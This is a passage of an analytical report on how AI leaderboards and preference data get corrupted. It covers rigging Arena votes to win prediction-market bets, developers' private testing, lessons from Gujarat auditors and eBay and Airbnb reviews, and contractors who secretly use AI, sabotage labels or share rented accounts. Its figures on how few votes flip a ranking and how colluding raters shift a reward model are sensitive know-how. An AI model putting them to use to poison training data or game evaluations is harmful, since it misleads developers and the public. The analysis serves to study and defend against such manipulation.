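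In both votes, one version of GPT-4 lost, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved it past another version of GPT-4 into first place. The researchers, who work at MIT and IBM, estimated how much each vote affected the gap between the two versions, deleted the most influential votes and then recalculated the scores in full. Upsets tend to have the most influence because the formula gives more weight to unexpected results.

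Other Arena rankings were slightly harder to change. Changing the leader required deleting 28 of 29,845 votes for questions about images and 18 of 10,501 for web design. MT-bench, a separate test in which experts judge answers to 80 carefully written questions, required deleting a much larger share, 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. The researchers attribute this to the experts and the questions, but MT-bench also has only six models, and six models are easier to rank if they differ a lot in ability.

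This doesn't mean that anyone can take first place with two false votes, because the researchers used hindsight to pick the two most useful votes out of 57,477, and the two leaders must have been practically level. Which of them was ahead shouldn't matter to someone choosing a chatbot, but it would matter to someone who had bet on the ranking.

### Betting on the winner

In January 2025, the prediction market Polymarket was taking bets on which company would top the Arena ranking at the end of the month. Mousterou (2025) recorded the odds at the time as 83% for Google's Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT.

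Early that year, a Reddit user claimed to have made money on two such markets by voting with an automated script. Arena denied that this could have worked, saying its defences could stop much more than a simple script. The post disappeared soon afterwards, reportedly at Arena's request, and only the replies survive. One reply puts the profit at $10,000 and another at $15,000.

The replies are good evidence that somebody made the claim, but they do little to show that it was true. The bettor may have voted thousands of times, had every vote filtered out, and won because the favoured model was going to win anyway. But the denial is also weaker than it looks because, as some commenters noticed, Arena described its defences without saying that it had found and blocked these particular votes. Only Arena has the records that could show whether it did.

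In the January 2025 paper on the cost of an attack, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. No case appears to have been publicly confirmed since then. In the summer of 2026, the security company Castle looked at prediction markets as a motive for bots, and its evidence on vote-rigging at Arena came from simulations and a small test of its own. Castle has a commercial reason to play up the threat, so it would presumably have mentioned a real case if it knew of one.

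*Best AI Model Odds* (Humphries, 2026) was still covering Polymarket's best-model markets in September. One of them will pay out according to Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2026. Under the rules listed by Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, a tie in rank goes to the model with the higher score, including any decimals that the leaderboard doesn't display, so a gap too small to see could decide who gets paid. Bettors can also profit from lower places. Accrue's *Which company has the third best AI model end of February?* describes a 2026 market that paid out on third place.

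Whether cheating pays depends on how much a bettor can win. Castle imagines an attack that raises the chance of a favourable result from 20% to 70%. For an attacker holding 50,000 shares that each pay $1 on that result, the attack is worth $25,000 on average. Some markets are too small for a gain of that size. Struct's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* shows 378 traders and about $89,000 in total trades. Spending $99,000 on new questions to win such a market would make no sense, but spending $440 plus the price of some accounts might.

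An attacker's false votes would also only need to stay in Arena's ranking until noon on the day of the payout. In June 2026 the song "Earrings" by Malcolm Todd briefly topped Spotify's daily US chart. Traders on Kalshi, another prediction market, had given him about a 2.5% chance of reaching number one that month. Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, but only after Kalshi had paid the winners. Nobody has proved that a bettor was behind the streams, and there is no evidence that Todd was involved.

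Markets have some protections against manipulation. A contract on Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?* bans trading by employees of the organization that supplies the result and by people with inside information, but this doesn't clearly cover a member of the public who plans to vote dishonestly. Markets can also use a ranking that doesn't depend on votes. According to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, one Kalshi contract depends on coding scores from LiveBench, which regularly rewrites its questions. Bettors can't vote on that result, though developers may still tune their models to the test.

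### When the platform favours some developers

A developer can also get an inflated score even when every voter is honest. Singh and colleagues examined data from 2 million contests and found that Arena let developers test several versions of a model privately, then publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

Part of the benefit of testing many versions is luck. If Meta had submitted 27 identical models, and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the best of them would have scored about 20 points too high on average. Arena estimates that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and correctly says that this bonus fades as new votes come in. But 11 points could easily determine the order of two close rivals in the days after a launch, when publicity matters most.

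The rest of the benefit lasts, because some versions do please Arena's voters more. The press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* describes how Meta's Maverick model rose to second place in April 2025, which confused users who didn't think it was that good. The version on Arena had been "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the one they could use. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, but this helps the public only if the developer releases the model that won the votes.

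The two sides also disagree about how fair the access was. Singh and her co-authors call the testing policy unstated, while Arena points out that it published the policy in March 2024 and that any developer can submit as many versions as the system has room for. Arena adds that in early 2025 it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, which employs many of the paper's authors. This reply is weaker than it seems, because the authors submitted some private versions for the study, and Cohere hadn't done any private testing before then. But Cohere competes on the leaderboard, so both sides have a stake in the dispute.

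Their dispute over open models' share of the data is mostly about which models count as open. Arena complained that the researchers put this share at only 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models whose developers release only the trained weights. The total is 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

The finding that some developers' models appeared far more often is harder to dismiss. On some days OpenAI's or Google's models had a sampling rate as high as 34%, about ten times the highest rate for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. That's a reasonable way to run a website, but it also gives the leading developers more data on what voters like.

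Singh and her co-authors recommended that Arena publish every score and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena planned a milder remedy, which was to mark the winner's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived if its developer had tested more than ten versions at once. The new votes would correct for lucky scores but wouldn't stop developers from tailoring models to Arena's voters.

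Arena has since become a large business. In September 2025 LMArena began selling evaluations to companies, including the laboratories whose models it ranks. Investors valued it at $1.7 billion in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). Its annualized revenue was $100 million in June, and its valuation had reached $3.1 billion by October, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena calls itself a neutral third party, and there is no public evidence that any customer has bought a better rank. But like an auditor, it earns money from companies with a strong interest in its results.

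## Auditors, eBay and Airbnb: raters who depend on those they rate

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories with a high potential to pollute must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. The state's High Court set up this system in 1996 because government inspections weren't working. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing a client. Companies usually choose and pay their financial auditors too.

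The rules required auditors to renew their certification every two years and barred them from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while visiting a textile factory three times a year and testing the samples should have cost about 40,000. Some auditors reportedly sold reports for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). At those prices, they can't have been taking all the measurements.

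### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. A lottery moved 233 of them to new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits, while the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

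- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

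To measure accuracy, the researchers compared the two readings for each pollutant *p*:

$$\Delta_p = \frac{\text{auditor's reading} - \text{recheck reading}}{\text{standard deviation of recheck readings}}$$

They averaged these differences separately for water and air pollutants, then took the mean of the two averages. An auditor whose readings matched the rechecks would score zero. The differences keep their signs, so a reading that is too high can offset one that is too low. The formula therefore penalizes consistent leniency much more than random error. That seems right, because emissions vary from day to day and even an honest auditor's reading won't match one taken ten days later.

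### Reports just under the legal limit

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some factories that were still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The legal limit for particulate matter, such as soot and dust, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre of boiler exhaust. Auditors working under the old rules reported that 93% of factories were within the limit, with 73% of factories in the narrow band between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit.

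The rechecks didn't show the cluster of readings that auditors had reported just below the limit. That cluster alone wouldn't prove that anyone cheated, because a factory might aim just below the limit to spend as little as possible on filters, but then the rechecks would have shown it too. They also showed more very clean factories than the auditors had reported, so it looks as if auditors often wrote down a safe number instead of taking a measurement.

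| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, from auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, from rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that auditors reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and rechecks, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

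The new rules cut false passes by about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far more factories just under the particulate limit than the rechecks found.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms in Gujarat worked under both sets of rules at the same time, which let the researchers compare each firm with itself. A firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The same firms that misreported for clients who could fire them were mostly honest about factories that couldn't. This should worry anyone who runs a rating system, because the usual response to bad ratings is to find and remove bad raters.

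Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases when a factory was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. A few extreme readings at factories under the old rules raise the estimate, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were real.

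### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't isolate the effect of any one part of the package, because every treated factory got all of it. With only 473 factories, testing each part separately wouldn't have taught the researchers much.

The timing is decent evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. Reported pollution at the treated factories had been falling during 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when the bonuses began. The other factories showed no such jump. But the researchers didn't randomize the bonuses, so something else that changed that January could be responsible. The evidence on rechecks is weaker. After a recheck at one of their clients under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately at other factories under those rules, presumably because they realized somebody might check there too.

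Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have worked. Firms that earned the higher fee at some factories still misreported at others. The higher fee was about 21,000 rupees above the usual price, which was less than the estimated 26,000 rupees that doing the work properly added to a firm's costs.

Duflo and her co-authors argue that the parts of the package depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business despite the rechecks. If nobody checked, auditors could collect the higher fee and still invent the readings. The argument is convincing, but the experiment tested the parts together, so someone who copies only the cheapest one can't cite it as evidence that this will work.

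The researchers tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per factory and its benefit at $7,300. They warn that the results might fade after two years, for example if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

### eBay sellers who hit back

Sellers on eBay could hurt buyers who rated them, even though the buyers didn't work for them. Until spring 2007, buyers and sellers rated each other as positive, neutral or negative, and each rating appeared on the site immediately. A seller who received a negative rating could give one back. That mattered to many buyers because about 65% of traders had both bought and sold, and a single score covered both roles.

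Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, analysed 700,000 trades while advising eBay on a redesign. Sellers tended to wait for the buyer to go first. They left feedback 87% of the time if the buyer already had, and 51% of the time if not. When both sides left a negative rating, the seller's came second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who left a negative rating did so a median of 0.77 days after a negative rating from the buyer, compared with 2.98 days after a positive one.

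Retaliation occurred in less than 1.2% of trades in which both sides left feedback, but it can be rare because the threat of it keeps buyers from complaining. Many unhappy buyers evidently said nothing. Two thirds of eBay users with any feedback had a perfect record, while Dellarocas and Wood, in an earlier study that Bolton and his co-authors cite, estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21% of trades.

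The economists considered two remedies. eBay could hide both ratings until each side had submitted one or a deadline had passed. Or it could keep the old ratings and let buyers add a separate score that sellers couldn't trace to them. They tested both designs with 192 students, who traded in simulated auctions for 60 rounds. After each auction, the seller chose the quality of the goods to deliver, which gave sellers ample opportunity to cheat.

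Under the old rules, the students achieved 47% of the possible gains from trade. Adding the untraceable score increased these gains by 27%. Hiding the ratings increased the gains by 16%, though this could have been due to chance. Hiding them also made people less willing to leave feedback. The share of sellers who rated their buyers fell from about 60% to 34%, and the share of buyers who rated their sellers from about 80% to 68%. Reciprocity encourages feedback, since some people leave a rating mainly in the hope of getting one back.

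eBay chose the untraceable score. Buyers could now give one to five stars for things like the accuracy of the description, and sellers saw only averages, and only after at least ten ratings. The difference in retaliation was enormous. When a buyer left a negative rating of the old kind, the seller responded with a negative rating 47% of the time. When a buyer gave the lowest untraceable score but a positive public rating, that happened 0.4% of the time.

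Many buyers rated the same purchase differently depending on whether the seller could respond. About 15% of those who gave a seller the lowest untraceable score still left a positive public rating, as did 30% of those who gave two stars.

It's harder to tell whether the new scores improved trade on the real site. Bolton and colleagues report that sellers with good scores became more likely to sell their goods and sellers with poor scores less likely, but eBay asked them to keep the data confidential.

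### Hidden reviews and paid reviews on Airbnb

Airbnb tested the remedy that eBay had rejected. In May and June 2014, it randomly selected some hosts and guests and hid their reviews of each other until both had posted their reviews or two weeks had passed. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) found that the share of guests' ratings with five stars fell from 74% to 73%, while the share of their reviews with negative text rose from 13% to 14%. *Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) describes a larger effect on revenge, with guests leaving 31% fewer one-star ratings. Airbnb extended the policy to the whole site in July 2014.

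Hiding reviews made people more willing to write them, the opposite of its effect in the eBay laboratory. The researchers credit curiosity, because the quickest way to read the review you had received was to write one for the other side. According to Boston University's *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*, the second review arrived 35% sooner than under the old system. The students in the laboratory had less to be curious about because they exchanged only ratings, without written comments, and they paid a small fee for each rating they gave.

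The effect on honesty was small, perhaps because the policy only delayed when the host read the review. A guest who didn't want to embarrass a friendly host still had the same reason to be polite. Some evidence of this politeness comes from software that Fradkin and colleagues trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones. It classified 19% of the reviews that came with low ratings as positive. They attribute this partly to the software's errors and partly to guests who misreported bad stays. They also found no sign that the policy helped guests avoid bad listings.

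Guests who don't leave reviews are another source of bias. Airbnb guests reviewed their hosts after only 69% of stays. In a second experiment, from 2014 to 2016, Airbnb offered a $25 coupon to some guests who had stayed at a listing with no reviews and hadn't written one. Holtz and Fradkin report that the offer increased the review rate by 70% and reduced the rate of five-star reviews by eight percentage points.

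Airbnb gave guests the same $25 whatever they wrote, so the payment gave them no reason to flatter the host. It changed who wrote reviews, adding guests who were less pleased with their stays than those who reviewed without payment. Ratings from volunteers alone had been too positive, even though nobody was cheating.

More reviews didn't improve the market, though. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) found no change in the number of nights sold and no improvement in the quality of later stays. The previous version of the study, *More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021), describes a temporary rise in bookings, but for shorter stays. Fradkin's account of the research for Platform Papers, also titled *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, adds that the paid reviews were less closely related to quality than ordinary ones. This may be because people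 who write a review to get a coupon don't think very hard about it.

### Kind raters and rising scores

Some raters inflate their ratings out of kindness. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found in *Reputation Inflation* that buyers' ratings of sellers had become much more positive over time in five online marketplaces. On Upwork, a website where companies hire freelancers, 80.7% of ratings were between 4.75 and 5 stars by 2014.

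*Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), an earlier version of the study, attributed at least 35–45% of the rise in ratings in one marketplace to lower standards. Freelancers may also have become better at their jobs.

Ratings rise because employers know a bad rating can lose a freelancer work, and most people don't like doing that to someone. What counts as a bad rating depends on what everyone else gets. Suppose three freelancers deserve three, four and five stars. Their average is four, so a kind employer gives the weakest one four stars, and the average rises to 4.33. Four stars is now below average, so the next kind employer gives five. If this goes on long enough, everyone gets five stars and the ratings no longer distinguish good freelancers from bad ones, even though the employers never colluded and each exaggerated only a little.

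A change in the marketplace's rules supports this account. Employers were candid in a new kind of feedback that the site at first kept private. When the site made it public, those scores began to inflate as well.

The usual format for AI preference data can't inflate in this way, because a rater who prefers answer A has to reject answer B. Star ratings and thumbs-up buttons can, since they let a rater approve of every answer.

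### Applying this to ratings of AI

A chatbot can't fire its raters or retaliate with a bad review, but its developer often pays them. A developer buying preference data for training usually wants accurate labels, because flattering ones would make its model worse, whereas a Gujarat factory had no such interest in an honest audit. But a developer paying for an evaluation it plans to advertise is in a position much closer to the factory's. An industry fund that paid evaluators a flat fee would remove their direct dependence on the developer.

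Who assigns the work also matters. Contractors don't choose what they rate, but the developer chooses the vendor, and a vendor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to please the developer, whatever it pays its raters. Randomly assigning evaluators to developers would remove that incentive, but developers would lose evaluators who know their systems well. Duflo and her co-authors acknowledge a similar problem with financial auditors, who need time to learn a client's books and might need assignments of more than a year.

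eBay's redesign suggests a sensible rule for who should see the verdicts. Sellers couldn't tell which buyer had given which score, but eBay could. A developer likewise needs a record of who supplied each label, but the team whose model is under review doesn't need the names, and averages would usually be enough for it.

AI feedback is much harder to check afterwards than a factory emissions reading. A second engineer can measure the same chimney, and a developer can similarly check answers about arithmetic or code. But no instrument can measure which reply to a panicking user was better, so a second rater can only give another opinion. If honest raters split 60–40 on a question, two of them chosen at random will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so docking a rater's pay for every mismatch would often punish honest people.

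The Gujarat pay formula suggests a better check, because it tested for a consistent lean across many readings. Suppose a developer rechecks 100 pairs in which one answer praises a certain product. If one rater chose the praise in 80% of them and independent raters in 60%, the gap of 20 points would be about three times its standard error. Chance would be unlikely to explain that gap, but the rater might simply like the product, whereas in Gujarat a gap that consistent meant that the auditor's numbers were wrong.

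## Contractors paid to rate AI answers

A laboratory that buys preference data usually has no direct contact with the people who produce it. The laboratory sends guidelines to a vendor, which recruits contractors through an online platform. The platform assigns the tasks, and other contractors review some of the work before the vendor delivers it.

Scale AI, an American vendor, runs Outlier, one of the largest of these platforms. Outlier treats its workers as independent contractors and pays them by the task to write prompts, rank chatbot answers and correct mistakes, according to *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026). The privacy group noyb puts their number at more than 900,000 and lists Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among Scale's customers (*AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, 2026). Meta bought 49% of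 Scale in June 2025, which gives Scale a conflict of interest when it supplies Meta's rivals.

Getting the work can take hours. A writer for The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, answered a LinkedIn message seeking postgraduates. The writer verified their identity, read long documents on how to rate answers for accuracy, writing style and safety, and then took an online assessment. The onboarding took seven or eight hours and paid $350.

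An Outlier contractor interviewed by Nieman Lab mostly works in 30-minute blocks, and most of her projects pay $17 to $20 an hour. She reads real, anonymized chats and rates the replies against a list of criteria. If a user asked for a cover letter, she checks that the letter fits the job description, is grammatical and has the right tone.

### What each pay rule rewards

A vendor can't easily tell whether a rater like her is trying. A preference usually has no right answer to check it against, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that the finished model's performance is a late and noisy sign of any one rater's effort. Platforms therefore rely on things they can count, such as finished tasks, minutes worked and agreement with a reviewer.

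Suppose a platform pays $5 per comparison (an invented figure). A rater who takes 15 minutes over each one earns $20 an hour, and one who takes three minutes earns $100. The platform could pay only for labels that match a reviewer's, but with two possible labels, a rater who tosses a coin every three minutes would match half the time and still earn $50 an hour. On questions that split honest raters 60–40, two honest raters agree only 52% of the time, so a careful rater who takes 15 minutes over each comparison would earn $10.40 an hour.

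Removing bad raters is a stronger deterrent, because they lose future income too. But on questions that split 60–40, a careful rater matches the reviewer only 52% of the time, and the platform would need about 2,500 reviewed labels from one person to distinguish that from the 50% expected from guessing, at two standard errors. On questions where 90% of honest raters prefer the same answer, a careful rater matches the reviewer 82% of the time, and about ten labels would be enough. This favors mixing in gold questions, which have a known right answer.

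Raters who want to keep their jobs can do better by guessing what the reviewer will say. On the 60–40 question, always picking the more popular answer matches the reviewer 60% of the time, compared with 52% for an honest opinion. If a fifth of raters did this, the popular answer's share would rise from 60% to 68%, and its fitted lead in the reward model from 0.41 to 0.75. This makes a divided public look more united than it is, though it doesn't reverse the result as a hostile bloc could.

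Hourly pay removes the direct reward for rushing, but platforms often limit the hours. Contractors for Outlier and its competitors get less money for overtime, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews. If a platform paid $20 an hour for the first 30 minutes of a task and nothing after that, a comparison that took 45 minutes would pay $13.33 an hour. Raters would have a reason to guess on the hardest questions or avoid them.

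Platforms can also police hourly work by monitoring the worker's computer. Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, describes a platform whose software treated mouse movement as a sign of work. Workers whose score fell below 65% risked losing access to tasks. Salomons got into the habit of moving the mouse while reading, and eventually stopped taking tasks that involved reading or watching videos. Most of his work was matching or describing images, but the same software would be even worse for comparing two long answers, which takes more reading.

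Reviewers who are paid a fixed fee per task earn more per hour by approving doubtful work if they have to write an explanation for rejections but not for approvals.

| Rule | What it may encourage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per comparison | Skimming | Inferred from the incentive |
| Less pay for overtime | Guessing on hard questions | Workers report the rule; the effect on labels is inferred |
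| Score for mouse movement | Avoiding long texts | One worker's account |
| Removal for disagreeing with reviewers | Guessing the expected answer | Inferred from the incentive |
| Fixed fee per review | Approving doubtful work | Inferred from the incentive |

No published study appears to have measured how any of these rules changes preference labels. The arithmetic shows only which behaviour pays best, and many people do careful work anyway because they take pride in it.

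### Fired for using AI

The quickest way for a contractor to finish a task is to let a chatbot do it. Because AI judgments cost much less than human ones, a contractor who passes off a chatbot's judgments as their own keeps nearly the whole fee for almost no work.

*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an investigation by the technology site 404 Media, found that vendors had dismissed multiple contractors for using AI to do their work. The contractors worked on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. One said that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, in which the employer questioned the "authenticity" of their work.

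The contractors who review this work look for repetitive words, certain punctuation habits and suspiciously fast completion. Under their written instructions, they can't use AI detection software, because it isn't reliable, and they must judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. They also can't tell a rater why they suspect AI use. This rule makes sense as a way to stop raters from adapting, but it leaves a wrongly accused rater with no way to answer the charge.

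Mercor, a vendor that employed two of Cox's sources, said its contracts ban using language models to complete projects. It removes anyone it confirms has done so. Those dismissals are decent evidence that Mercor enforces the ban and that some people break it, but they can't show how many go undetected. Most of the warning signs are also features of writing, such as punctuation, so they can't expose a contractor who asks a chatbot which answer is better and then clicks on it.

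Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies and sometimes chose the worst answer to sabotage the training. At other times, the contractor paid no attention and picked at random. This is one anonymous account, but it is a rare case of a paid rater directly admitting to supplying poisoned labels.

The contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. That's probably right for a lone saboteur. Suppose 300 raters supply equal numbers of labels, and 90% of the honest labels go to the better answer. If one of the 300 always picks the worse answer, the better answer's share falls from 90% to 89.7%. The saboteur would matter more on a narrow subject that few other people rate, or if many contractors felt the same way.

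### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

In June 2025, the business magazine Inc. reported on internal documents about work that Scale had done for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. The program, Bulba Experts, was supposed to employ specialists. According to Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, the documents describe a large amount of "spam", defined as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

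Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers still got paid, and that some came back after Scale had caught them. A former queue manager, whose job was to review and approve work, said nobody checked whether people had the degrees that clients asked for. The manager also described getting a batch of 800 spammers on one team, with too few staff to track them down.

Scale's countermeasures were crude. In memos and guidelines, it called for excluding contributors from certain countries, including Kenya and Pakistan, which would have shut out honest people as well. It also advised supervisors to screen entries with ZeroGPT, a program meant to detect AI writing. Two years later, reviewers on OpenAI projects were told not to use such tools.

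A Scale spokesperson called the story inaccurate and said the company had safeguards "to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Such safeguards are compatible with the claim that contractors submitted a lot of spam. The dispute is over how much of it reached Google, and outsiders can't settle that without comparing what the contractors submitted with what Google received.

A vendor that struggles to remove bad writing will probably find bad preference labels even harder to remove. A reader can easily recognize gibberish, but a random choice between A and B looks the same as a considered one.

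### How often do crowd workers use AI?

Vendors don't publish rates of AI use among their raters. The best available measurements come from websites where researchers pay people to answer surveys and do small tasks, mainly Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. The measured rates vary widely.

| Setting | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, summarizing text, 2023 | Workers who used AI | 33–46% |
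| Mechanical Turk, privacy survey, 2025 | Respondents who used AI | Over 80% |
| Prolific, privacy survey, 2025 | Respondents who used AI | Under 10% |
| Prolific, many kinds of study, 2022–2026 | Submissions completed with AI help | 1% |

The 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues, an early warning that is still widely quoted, came from a single task that chatbots do very well. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) used a more ordinary survey about drones and privacy with 250 people, and counted anyone who appeared to write at least one answer with AI. It relied on signs such as copying and pasting, so its figures are also estimates. On Prolific, it detected no AI use among 50 people who were simply asked not to use it. On Mechanical Turk, disabling copy and paste lowered the quality of the data.

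Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) had much better evidence in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched 712,930 submissions to chat histories donated by 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. About 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it helped with only 1% of submissions. Twenty-one people, or 5% of the workers, produced 64% of the assisted submissions, an average of more than 200 each.

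Researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. They approved all 60 assisted submissions to studies that explicitly banned AI. About half of the assisted submissions included answers such as ratings or multiple-choice selections, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't check because it covers only open-ended questions.

The 1% figure could be too low for Prolific as a whole, because most of these workers also used other chatbots, whose records the researchers didn't collect. It could also be too high, since the sample included only regular ChatGPT users. AI rating work might attract more cheating than the average Prolific study, because workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer and better-paid studies, and judging two long technical answers often takes a while and pays well. But vendors threaten raters with dismissal, which the researchers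 evidently didn't do.

Excluding the 21 heaviest AI users cut the rate from 1% to 0.4%. If AI use is as concentrated among a vendor's raters, the vendor should be able to remove much of the problem the same way. But the researchers identified those users from donated chat histories, which a vendor doesn't have.

### Accounts for sale

Outlier hires worldwide and pays according to local wages, so an account registered in Europe or the United States can earn far more than one in Kenya or India. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in these accounts. The reporters, Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people offered accounts on Outlier, Prolific and other platforms.

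Some sellers want a single payment. In other deals, the account's owner lets someone else do the work and splits the earnings with them. When the reporters advertised for workers and offered 40%, one man replied that this was "not bad", but the Canadian owner of another account gave him 50%. One seller claimed to obtain ten working accounts a day.

Another man in Kenya, whom the reporters call Mugo, said he ran a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. If this is true, one person controlled access to 40 supposedly separate raters. It also suggests that Outlier's checks catch many such accounts. An American student who works for Outlier in Germany told the reporters that the company had started banning significantly more people.

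Claims like Mugo's come from people advertising their services to strangers, and at least some of the offers are scams. The reporters paid $100 for an account, were asked for another $50, and never received the account. Several workers sent them screenshots as proof of past work, which is some evidence, but nobody knows how many accounts are used by someone other than the registered owner.

Outlier didn't directly answer when asked whether it could be sure that the person who signed up was the person doing the work. Its spokesperson said that every contributor must pass an identity check, and that the company promptly investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary.

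When someone rates answers through a rented account, the laboratory doesn't know whose judgment it is buying. If it wanted to know what Canadians think of an answer, for example, it could get the opinion of somebody in Nairobi. The labels may still be good, because the person renting the account may be conscientious, and some of those who contacted the reporters claimed to have skills in mathematics, chemistry and biology.

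### Many raters, one source

The statistical damage is greater when several accounts repeat one person's opinion. Suppose a developer asks 100 accounts whether they prefer long or short answers, and one person controls 40 of them. If source *i* controls $k_i$ accounts and always votes the same way with all of them, the effective number of independent raters is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{(\sum k_i)^2}{\sum k_i^2}$$

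The 60 honest accounts each add 1 to the sum in the denominator, and the person with 40 accounts adds 40², or 1,600. The effective number of raters is therefore 10,000 divided by 1,660, or about six. If opinion were split 60–40, the estimated share would have a standard error of about 20 percentage points, compared with five for 100 independent raters. If the developer knew which accounts belonged to the same person, it could count them as one rater and have 61 independent raters.

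The labels from Mugo's 40 accounts could still be fairly independent if 40 members of his team each used their own judgment. It would be a problem if he told them all how to judge, or if a few people did most of the work.

Chatbots can produce the same effect among raters who don't know each other. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) found that two answers from one AI model often aren't independent, even after accounting for a third answer from the same model. Two raters who separately consult the same chatbot can therefore share its quirks, and a developer can't fully correct for them by asking the chatbot once. More encouragingly, the paper found that people also agree with one another in ways that none of the tested models reproduced, at least on the subjective tasks in the experiment.

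*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers, 44 of whom had seen answers from crowd workers that they believed came from AI. Fourteen of them cited high similarity between different workers' answers as a sign. Similarity is most useful as a clue in free text. Two preference labels can only match or differ, so a developer would have to compare many labels from two raters to see that they agree too often.

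If enough raters consulted the same chatbot, they could overturn a majority just as a colluding bloc can. A developer who pays for human labels partly to avoid the biases of AI judges would then be paying human rates for labels with those same biases.

AI assistance can improve labels when the developer knows about it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that AI annotation with human checking worked better than people alone, especially on objective questions that a model with tools can verify. Adding examples retrieved for each case to this process gave agreement rates of 93% and 84% on two measures, compared with 81% and 76% for people without AI tools. But the researchers also found strong biases that differed from one model to another. They could look for these biases because they knew which models they were using, whereas a laboratory whose contractors secretly use AI doesn't know there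 is anything to correct.

No public study has linked spam, sabotage, rented accounts or secret AI use among contractors to a measured change in a released model. Landymore speculates that Scale's spam might explain some of the errors in Google's AI Overviews. To test that, someone would need to retrain the model without the suspect labels, and only the developer has the data to do so.

### The cost of watching raters

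One response is to monitor contractors more closely. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes to detect AI use in surveys, and they told their participants about the recording in advance. Similar monitoring is much harder to refuse for people who earn their living on a platform.

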